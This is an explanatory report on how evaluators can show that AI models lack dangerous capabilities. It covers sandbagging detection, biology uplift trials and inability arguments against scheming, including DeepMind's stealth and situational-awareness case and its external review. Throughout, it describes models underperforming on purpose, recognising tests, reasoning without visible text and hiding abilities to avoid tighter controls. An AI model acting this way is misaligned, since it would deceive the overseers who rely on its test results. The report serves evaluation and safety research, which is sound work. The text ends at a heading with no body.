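Some clinical checks don't transfer to models. People who try to produce random answers switch between right and wrong too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%, and Orthey and colleagues had some success in detecting this among students pretending to be color-blind. But evaluators usually put each question to a model in a separate conversation, so the model has no record of whether its last answer was right, and evaluators can't use the order of its right and wrong answers to detect deliberate underperformance.

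### A blind trial of detection methods

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well skilled people can detect underperformance when someone is trying to fool them. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to work out which ones.

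In the first phase, the detectors could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. After 160 hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three ordinary models, and the only model they were confident a developer should deploy was a sandbagger. In the second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

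Training was much more successful at restoring performance. The researchers trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test problem, written by a stronger model. This restored the performance of both sandbagging models on the tests where they had been underperforming. The detectors ran out of time before trying it on one of them, so that result comes from an analysis after the game. For the model that underperformed on only one test, training on examples from other tests did not help.

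Ordinary models sometimes improved after training too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and an unaltered comparison model gained the same amount on a test of reasoning. A rise in score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging.

The reason a score rose matters much less for a claim that a capability is absent. If one example adds 10 points to a model's score, the first score understated what an attacker could get from it, whether or not the model was underperforming on purpose. The exception is when the example gives away the answers. Most of the models became nearly unbeatable at tic-tac-toe after training on a single game, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves from that game.

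Taylor and colleagues caution that their sandbagging models were artificial. The researchers trained them directly to underperform unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt, which let them confirm that the ability was still there. Performance may be easier to restore in these models than in one that underperforms because of goals it has developed, and that kind of model might also resist the training used to restore it. The artificial models may be harder to detect than models that come to underperform by accident. Both sandbagging models were versions of the same original model, and the project included only ten models and one team of detectors, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate.

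Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct examples of the test tasks to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to prove that it is there. An outside evaluator who can only send questions to a model can't do this training. The first phase of the game suggests that such an evaluator could easily miss sandbagging, even with weeks to study the answers.

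## Showing that a model gives no uplift

An evaluator who has ruled out shortcuts, suppressed knowledge and sandbagging may be sure that a model knows almost none of the answers in WMDP-Bio, but that doesn't show that the model gives people no uplift. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it, and a question set tests only the model. If 30% of people succeed with the model and 30% succeed without it, the uplift is zero, however much the model knows.

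### How an uplift trial works

The usual way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give one group the model and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar in ability and motivation, on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

The participants in a trial should resemble the attackers the claim is about. A trial with undergraduates can support a claim about novices but provides little evidence about trained virologists. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

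The control group normally has the internet, since an attacker would have it too. If the control group had nothing, the measured uplift would include everything that people could have found with a search engine. Researchers also have to stop the control group from using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such studies, warns that control participants who use AI unofficially shrink the difference between the groups. A trial that doesn't prevent this could find no uplift even if the model gives a lot.

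The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, and researchers have to be able to check the outcome. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide, a short chain of amino acids. A chemical analysis showed whether they had succeeded.

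Researchers can report the effect as a difference or a ratio, and the choice matters when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 50% to 52% are both differences of two percentage points, but the first triples the success rate and the second multiplies it by only 1.04. The measure must also be able to reach the level that would cause concern. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe a written trial in which Anthropic compared people's plans for acquiring bioweapons. The company's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of participants who had only the internet. Those participants scored 25%, so participants with the model would have needed 125%. That could be possible if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the scoring rules.

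### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them first had four hours of training in using language models. Random assignment then gave 77 of them the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen out hazardous requests, were off.

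The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling two loops of DNA called plasmids, and producing a harmless virus that makes cells glow. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

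| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with the models and five without. The models made no detectable difference on the main outcome, which the team had registered in advance.

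There were some signs that the models helped. Participants with the models finished the cell task about six days sooner. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step, except the last step of plasmid assembly. Combining the data from all five tasks, the team estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval ranges from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

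### "No uplift detected" and "uplift smaller than"

Under the guidelines, a trial can be summarized as showing that models gave novices no uplift only if it was large and precise enough to find an effect. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not meet this standard. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but both groups did far worse, which left too few successes to compare. The team calculates that, given the internet group's actual results, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

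The interval's upper limit is 2.62, so the data are hard to reconcile with the models tripling the likelihood of success on the core tasks, but they are compatible with a doubling. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a range for the effect from about 10 percentage points of harm to 7 points of benefit. That range excludes an uplift of 15 points, which METR uses as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

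An equivalence test would have needed a margin fixed beforehand, and the guidelines recommend considering such a test when researchers expect little or no effect. Active Site designed its trial to detect a benefit, not to rule one out. Its result would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of three times the control group's success rate, but failed with a margin of twice that rate. If the models had no effect and 6.6% of people succeeded in each group, a trial would need roughly 370 people per group, nearly five times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of showing that the models less than doubled the success rate. An easier task would reduce this number because more people would finish it, but it would also be less like the real one.

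Forecasts provide some evidence for choosing a margin. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict the trial's results before they knew the outcome. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result excludes a fivefold uplift on the core tasks, but anyone who considers a smaller increase in that likelihood unacceptable needs a lower margin. The forecasts are also opinions rather than measurements. The forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help.

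The guidelines include a template for reporting results, with places for the people, the model, the comparison, the effect and the period. For the Active Site study, it would read roughly like this: among novices working for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, access to mid-2025 models multiplied the rate of completing the core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. Applying this result to other people, models or tasks would need further evidence. A statement in this form is much harder to misread than "no uplift", though the guidelines are new and nobody has tested whether following them improves studies.

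### High scores and weak help

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR. Yet the trial's models gave novices no detectable help in finishing the core tasks. A model's ability to answer expert-level questions evidently doesn't guarantee that it will be useful to a beginner.

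The work's physical demands could explain the gap. Biologists call know-how that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and video may be a better way to teach that kind of skill. Novices may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to improve results.

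Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without the models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while participants with the models became less convinced that the models helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation: the models often gave wrong advice. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they studied the participants' conversations with the models and their lab notebooks. They focused on plasmid assembly, where participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and pick a method for joining them. A person can make both choices at a computer, without manual skill.

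In the original data, 56 people in the model group had requested the correct fragments, but only 12 of them, about one in five, went on to make the correct plasmids. That rate overstates the failures of hands-on skill, because many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, and four of those chose a method that couldn't work. Of the 29 who had a chance of success in the laboratory, 12 (41%) succeeded.

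If all 60 people who had requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have produced the plasmids instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the models' mistakes did the most damage in plasmid assembly, and its last step was the only one of the 22 steps that the model group didn't complete at a higher rate than the other group. Better advice could plausibly have changed the overall result.

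The explanation also affects how long the result remains useful. If manual skill had been the only obstacle, better models would have made little difference. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found and handle badly written prompts better. This removes one of the main reasons for expecting the old result to hold, though it doesn't prove that the new models would give novices uplift, because the reanalysis didn't test novices using them in the laboratory.

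Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's control group provides evidence for and against this view. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, a task often thought to require a mentor, but fewer than 7% completed the whole sequence.

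### How a null result expires

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR. Participants received new models as developers released them, but GPT-5 arrived with only about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results are therefore mainly about models that were available in June 2025. Hong and colleagues, who published the results in February 2026, advise against using them as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

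Running a trial for every release isn't practical. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team over a year to set up and run, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Adding another model to a trial is relatively cheap, because most of the money goes to recruiting participants and running the laboratory.

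An old null result can still be evidence about a weaker model. Suppose a developer filters a small model's training data, and the model then does worse than o3 on biology questions, on choosing DNA fragments and on troubleshooting. If o3 and its contemporaries didn't triple novices' success, this model probably wouldn't either. This may be the best use of a low score in an argument about uplift, because it ranks the model below others whose effect on people researchers have measured. But the trial was too imprecise to rule out a doubling, so this argument can't rule one out either. A poor score on WMDP-Bio alone also isn't enough, since a model that knows no virology might still help with the sequence analysis or planning.

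METR's proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which developers of models with downloadable weights can't do. Most models that score near chance are small open models or experimental versions of them, so their developers need evidence of no uplift before release, and that evidence has to account for users who train the model further.

### A model that can read what it doesn't know

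A model can score well and still give little uplift, and the reverse is also possible. A model that knows nothing about a subject could still help someone who gives it the right documents. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* can at least use such documents. They did badly from memory but well on the open-book test described earlier, where the prompt contained the relevant abstract.

The same paper replies in a footnote that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. The test's design strengthens this reply, because the team asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. A model that answers such questions correctly therefore hasn't shown that it can help a person who already has the abstract.

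The reply is less convincing for harder material. An attacker may have hundreds of papers that are full of unfamiliar terms and that contradict one another or leave out steps. A model that could find the relevant passages, explain them and apply them to a failed experiment would save a novice a great deal of work, even if it had learned none of the biology in training. However, the models in the experiment were small and had not been trained as assistants, and answering a question from one abstract is much simpler than giving this kind of help.

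A trial could settle the question by giving two groups the same collection of harmless papers and giving one of them the filtered model as well. The difference between their results would be the uplift from the model's ability to read. Until someone runs such a trial, a developer can reasonably claim that filtering makes a model less useful to an attacker who has no sources, but can't claim this for an attacker who has them. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that companies serving a model from their own computers could make use of this difference by filtering the training data and letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive papers.

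### Evidence short of a laboratory trial

Most claims about uplift have to rely on quicker tests that fall between a question set and a laboratory trial. Turner (2026) reviews these tests in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* to show how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. The table lists the main types and the questions a poor result would leave unanswered.

| Evidence | What it measures | What a poor result leaves open |
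|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | What the model can select from a list | Help with material that the user supplies |
| Writing and troubleshooting protocols | Quality of the model's advice | Help with parts of the work, or to a user who can correct it |
| Agent tasks | What the model can finish alone with tools | Help to someone who can do the steps it fails |
| Expert red-teaming | What a few specialists can get from the model | What other people could get with more time |
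| Trial with written tasks | Improvement in people's answers or plans | Help with physical work |
| Trial in a laboratory | Improvement in people's physical results | Small effects, newer models and longer projects |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether non-experts could write feasible protocols (written instructions for an experiment) for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to succeed as those with only the internet, and that AISI used a real laboratory in the testing. This can be consistent with Active Site's result because writing a feasible protocol is only one stage of the work. Participants in Active Site's trial also got further with the early steps when they had models, but most of them still didn't finish.

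The same article describes internal AISI studies in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Without a control group, this isn't evidence of uplift. In Active Site's study, 69% of novices with model access learned to grow human cells, but so did 55% of those without it. Someone who saw only the first figure might have credited the models with the novices' success.

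Written trials have the same limits as written protocols. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer and found substantial uplift. This is good evidence that novices can get useful answers from a model, and counts against the idea that only experts know what to ask, but it doesn't show that the novices could carry out the experiments.

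Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring the help a novice in a laboratory needs. However, Ho and Berg criticize one widely used set, in which researchers insert errors into published protocols and ask models to find them, because a real attacker could download the correct version. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP, whose questions they compare to a science quiz, because the virology test covers practical problems that are hard to look up.

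**Agent tasks.** An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. If an agent can finish a task alone, its user doesn't need the skill to do it, which avoids the problem of novices who don't know how to prompt a model. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can reproduce published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers withhold parts of such tools to prevent misuse, and that safeguard would fail if an agent could rebuild them. GPT-6.2 Astra's high scores on this kind of task, mentioned earlier, are therefore a serious warning sign.

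A failure is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found models did better on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. That fits the trouble Active Site's participants had with plasmids a year earlier. But a model that fails somewhere in a long design task might still do most of it correctly, and a person who can repair the remaining errors would get real help. An evaluator should therefore score each step as well as the final result.

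Agent tests also need a threshold for concerning uplift, because without one even a very low score can't show that the uplift is small enough. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet have such a threshold for this test.

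**Expert red-teaming.** OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive ideas about new biological threats from a version of the same model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialized knowledge might, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is valuable evidence about new threats because experts can notice a dangerous idea that no answer key would contain. But there were only two experts, and outsiders can't check their judgment because publishing the details could be dangerous. The result also doesn't show whether the model could help an attacker copy a known pathogen, which requires no new ideas.

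Question sets remain useful for comparing models if they are hard enough. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, though a harder group still does. PhD-level specialists averaged 38% on AISI's biology questions, and models far surpassed them some time ago, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But AISI considers knowledge alone far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

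Ho and Berg regard poor benchmark results as a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, and good results as highly ambiguous. The first judgement is reasonable for an ordinary model whose score reflects its full unaided ability. It is much less safe for a model altered to score badly, or one that will have documents and tools. They also warn that a laboratory trial may overstate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, as Active Site did. It may also understate uplift, because a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks.

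## Showing that a model lacks abilities needed for deception

The danger studied in an uplift trial comes from the person using the model. Researchers also worry about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. A developer can argue that a model has no tendency to scheme, or that it is too poor at deception to do serious harm by scheming. The second is called an inability argument, and the evidence for it is mostly low scores on tests of the abilities that deception requires.

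### Ability and tendency

A model's tendency to deceive is how often it deceives when it has the chance, while its ability is how well it could deceive if it tried. Evaluators measure the tendency by putting a model in realistic situations without telling it to deceive anyone and counting how often it misbehaves. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% in a red-teaming version of the test. Evaluators measure the ability by giving the model a devious goal and checking whether it can achieve that goal without raising suspicion.

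A claim that a model can't deceive effectively matters most when tests show that it tends to deceive. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google accepts that this could affect users in rare situations but judges severe harm very unlikely, because the model isn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google's conclusion therefore depends on low scores being a reliable sign of low ability.

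Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) claims separately that Claude Opus 4 has weak deception abilities on complex tasks and that it lacks consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic supported the first claim with three evaluations, but said it was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's best performance.

### Component abilities and their tests

To deceive its developer over a long period, a model would probably need to identify what kind of system it is, detect when someone is testing it, and track what people believe. It would also have to plan without writing the plan where others can read it.

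Laine, Chughtai and colleagues tested the first of these abilities in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), which introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset of more than 13,000 questions. Some questions ask a model for facts about itself or predictions of its own behavior, and others ask whether a text comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested scored above chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

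In their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be an evaluation. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation higher than a randomly chosen example of real use, so guessing gives 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, compared with 92% for people.

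Kosinski's 2024 paper *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* tested whether models can track other people's beliefs, using tasks adapted from a test that psychologists give children. In a typical story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model must predict where the owner will look for it. Each of the 40 tasks had eight versions, including ones in which the owner knows about the move, and a model had to get all eight right. Guessing at random between two answers each time would succeed once in 256 tries on average. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in June 2023, about as many as six-year-olds.

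These models are old, and a developer would need strong evidence to claim that a current frontier model lacks one of these abilities. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve these abilities, since an assistant is more useful when it understands its situation and its user's beliefs.

More recent figures on test recognition are harder to interpret. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This rate has no chance level. A model that also suspected this in 96% of ordinary conversations couldn't tell the two apart and would score 50% on Needham and colleagues' measure. Such a model might still behave carefully in every test, so an evaluator would have reason to worry about either result.

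### Two-step questions without written reasoning

If you know that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing, you can work out where Russ's spouse was born. A model can do this easily if it writes down the intermediate step. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) asked whether models can do it when they write only the answer. If models couldn't combine even two facts without writing out the intermediate step, they would probably have to write out any complicated plan, and people could monitor the text.

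The team invented 693 pairs of facts like these, so that no model could have seen the answers before. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the individual facts and on two-step questions and answers for 450 of the pairs. They then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243.

The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was at chance. The team also checked the probability that two of the models assigned to the correct answer, and it was about the same as for a random answer from another question. So those two models didn't have partial knowledge that accuracy alone would not show.

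The team tried hard to make the models succeed, but neither of two changes to the training helped. A model processes text in layers, one after another, so it can use one fact to look up a second only if the second is stored in a later layer. In one experiment, the researchers forced the facts into that order by training different layers on each. In another, they rewarded a model for representing the intermediate person in its activations.

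This null result had unusually strong support because the models knew the facts, understood the questions and had practiced on hundreds of similar ones. It would have been easy to conclude that language models can't combine facts without writing out their reasoning.

But further experiments by the same team showed that this conclusion would have been wrong. Llama 3 8B answered some two-step questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It also answered some correctly when only one of the facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model had already learned in its original training who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly,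 well above chance. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so its score was roughly a third of what it would have been if it had always combined the facts it knew.

The chance-level result therefore held for pairs of invented facts learned separately in late training, but not for the facts that models normally use. Balesni and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference. Their experiment shows that a positive control can mislead, because the models' success with written steps proved that they had the facts but not that they held them in a form they could combine internally.

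Tests on real facts can instead overstate a model's ability to reason. A model may name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" without any reasoning, because many documents mention the song, the singer and the spouse together. Schulz (2025) points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that tests without written reasoning can overstate a model's ability if it reasons in its answer, or understate it if evaluators don't get its best performance.

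Later work found that the result also depends on scale and on what else is in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models two-step questions about a person's birth year, which required going through another person. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version without background text. Only the largest models, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on the two-step questions. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

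An evaluator who tested only the smaller models, or put a page of text before the question, could have concluded that this kind of training doesn't produce the ability. According to the paper, three-step questions will probably need even larger training runs. Frontier models are already far larger than eight billion parameters, and AISI reported in December 2026 that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. So even if small models fail two-step questions, a developer can't assume that a dangerous plan would have to appear in a model's written reasoning.

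### Bounding a near-chance result on introspection

Noticing changes to its own computation might also help a model deceive. Evaluators sometimes alter a model's activations to bring out hidden knowledge, and a model that noticed could realize it was being tested. Ferrara tested eight open models for this ability. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the equivalence test put the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

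A model can't beat chance by always giving the same answer. If it always says its computation has changed, it is right on every altered run and wrong on every unaltered one, so it scores exactly 50%. Ferrara planned further controls, including random changes that disrupt the model just as much as the real ones, but that control worked as intended for only one model. This would matter if the models had done well, because they might have been noticing general damage, but it matters much less for a null result.

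The bound applies to all eight models together. If one model supplied an eighth of the trials and the other seven had no advantage, that model's advantage could be about eight times the bound, or 1.2 points. This is still small, but an evaluator making a claim about a particular model should calculate a bound for that model.

The result also depends on which part of a model's answer the evaluator scores. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, so an evaluator who asked only for a yes or no would have learned nothing about whether Ferrara had altered its activations. But the model's stated confidence was lower when he had, and that confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with a score of 64.7%. This is 14.7 points above chance, nearly a hundred times the bound for the yes-or-no answers.

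The study tested models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara cites earlier work by Lindsey in which larger models sometimes did detect a concept researchers had inserted into their activations, with no false alarms in a hundred unaltered runs. The precise bound for small open models therefore doesn't apply to frontier models.

### Google DeepMind's inability case

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, from May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. The argument has two parts:

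- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled people. Situational awareness here means working out and using details of the setting in which the model operates, and stealth means getting around oversight.
- Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The high threshold for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. According to DeepMind, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be equally skilled to succeed at sabotage.

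Google repeated the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. Its results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models. Google concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed to reach the company's threshold.

These challenges have no useful chance level, because an agent is unlikely to complete one by guessing. But there are so few challenges that the results leave a great deal of uncertainty. If the challenges were a random sample of the situations that matter, the 95% upper limit on the share the model could handle would be 56% for situational awareness and 75% for stealth. They aren't a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

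At the time, Google had no explicit criteria for accepting risk based on these scores. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, gives them more weight. It defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which Google could no longer rule out a model "significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. If Google's assessment places a model below this level and all its other thresholds, it deems the risk acceptable. If a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses its misalignment risk, including in high-risk uses inside the company. Google may then add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

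Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's original case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), also published in April. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and publishing its tests, then judged how strongly the results supported each claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

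| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It isn't reliably stealthy at the level of the most skilled people on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks that level of stealth in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the kinds of situational awareness the tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The results are weaker evidence about real use than about the tasks themselves. Nine of the 11 situational awareness challenges depend on the same insight, that the model can't finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could fail them because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Most of the challenges take place in a single session, while a deployed model might learn about its surroundings over many sessions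 or find the details in its prompt.

An employee might paste a description of the company's security into the prompt, and the model then wouldn't need to discover it. This possibility weakens DeepMind's claim that lacking one of the two abilities is enough for safety, so the reviewers would require DeepMind to show that both are absent.

The reviewers also dispute the threshold for stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both events were accidents, not examples of scheming, but they suggest that a single harmful change can pass ordinary review and do enormous damage without exceptional stealth, so a scheming model might need to get only one such change approved.

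The comparison with employees has other weaknesses, some of which DeepMind listed. A model can work faster than people can check its work, and a company may supervise it less closely to save money. DeepMind also had few human results, and they varied widely. In one of its tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The reviewers consider this more a test of persuasion than of stealth, but persuasion alone could cause harm.

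The reviewers judged the case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model. They had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the case that way or had meant it only as research. Their criticism is strongest if Google relies on the same tests to accept the risk from new models, as its framework now allows.

The case also can't simply transfer to Google's customers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work beside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying model, which frontier developers don't currently provide.

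### When the ability under test can lower the score

On most tests, a model with more of the ability being tested gets a higher score, but this may not be true of tests for abilities needed for deception. A model that recognizes a test, and understands that a high score would lead to tighter controls, has a reason to fail. If it fails on purpose, its situational awareness lowers its score on a test of situational awareness. A very low score could therefore come from a model with almost none of the ability or from one with a lot of it.

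In their review, Barrett and colleagues write that DeepMind's case "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate". DeepMind acknowledged that a model might underperform deliberately, but the reviewers found no argument ruling this out.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the problem matters. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that a model has the ability. A model without it would fail the test 95% of the time, while a model with it would fail 10% of the time if it tried its best and 90% if it tried to hide the ability.

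| Chance that a model with the ability would hide it | Probability that the model has the ability, after it fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 29% |

If a model with the ability would certainly hide it, failing the test lowers the evaluator's probability that the model has the ability by only one percentage point. How likely a model is to hide an ability depends on its tendencies. A developer therefore needs evidence about those tendencies, even if it argued that the model lacks the ability so that it wouldn't have to provide such evidence.

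Tests of tendency have the opposite problem, because their results depend on the model's ability. In the simulated scenarios, Gemini models usually acted more safely when they recognized a test, although recognition sometimes led them to misbehave. The rate of 2% to 3% could therefore understate how often they would misbehave in real use. A developer could reply that a model is too poor at recognizing tests for this to matter. Anthropic cites Opus 4's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations as one reason to think that deception hadn't distorted its finding about the model's goals. This argument is reasonable, but it can't be the only support for a claim about goals if the claim about ability itself assumes that the model wasn't hiding anything.

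Evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. They can train the model on correct solutions to the tasks, as researchers do to remove sandbagging, and see whether its score rises. They can also look for the ability in the model's activations, as Ferrara did with a simple classifier. But that classifier learned from labeled examples of altered and unaltered runs, and nobody has equally clear examples of a frontier model recognizing a test and hiding that it has done so.

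Testing many versions of a model during training can help too. If situational awareness develops gradually, a model will probably recognize some tests before it can consistently hide that it recognizes them, so its score should rise before it falls. But evaluators could miss the rise if an ability appears suddenly between one model and a much larger one. Two-step reasoning, for example, appeared only in the largest models in *Physics of Language Models*.

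A fall in the score from one model to the next is worth investigating. Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models on Oversight Pattern, one of the stealth challenges. The drop may have an innocent explanation, such as a change in training that made the model less willing to pursue a devious goal. Before counting the lower score as evidence of inability, Google could train the model on successful solutions to that challenge and test it again.

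## Reporting and auditing a claim of absence

An outsider who wants to check that a model lacks a capability usually has only the model report (also called a system card), which the developer publishes alongside a new model. If the report gives only a score of 26%, the outsider can't calculate an upper limit, rule out refusals or tell which version of the model took the test.

### What a model report has to disclose

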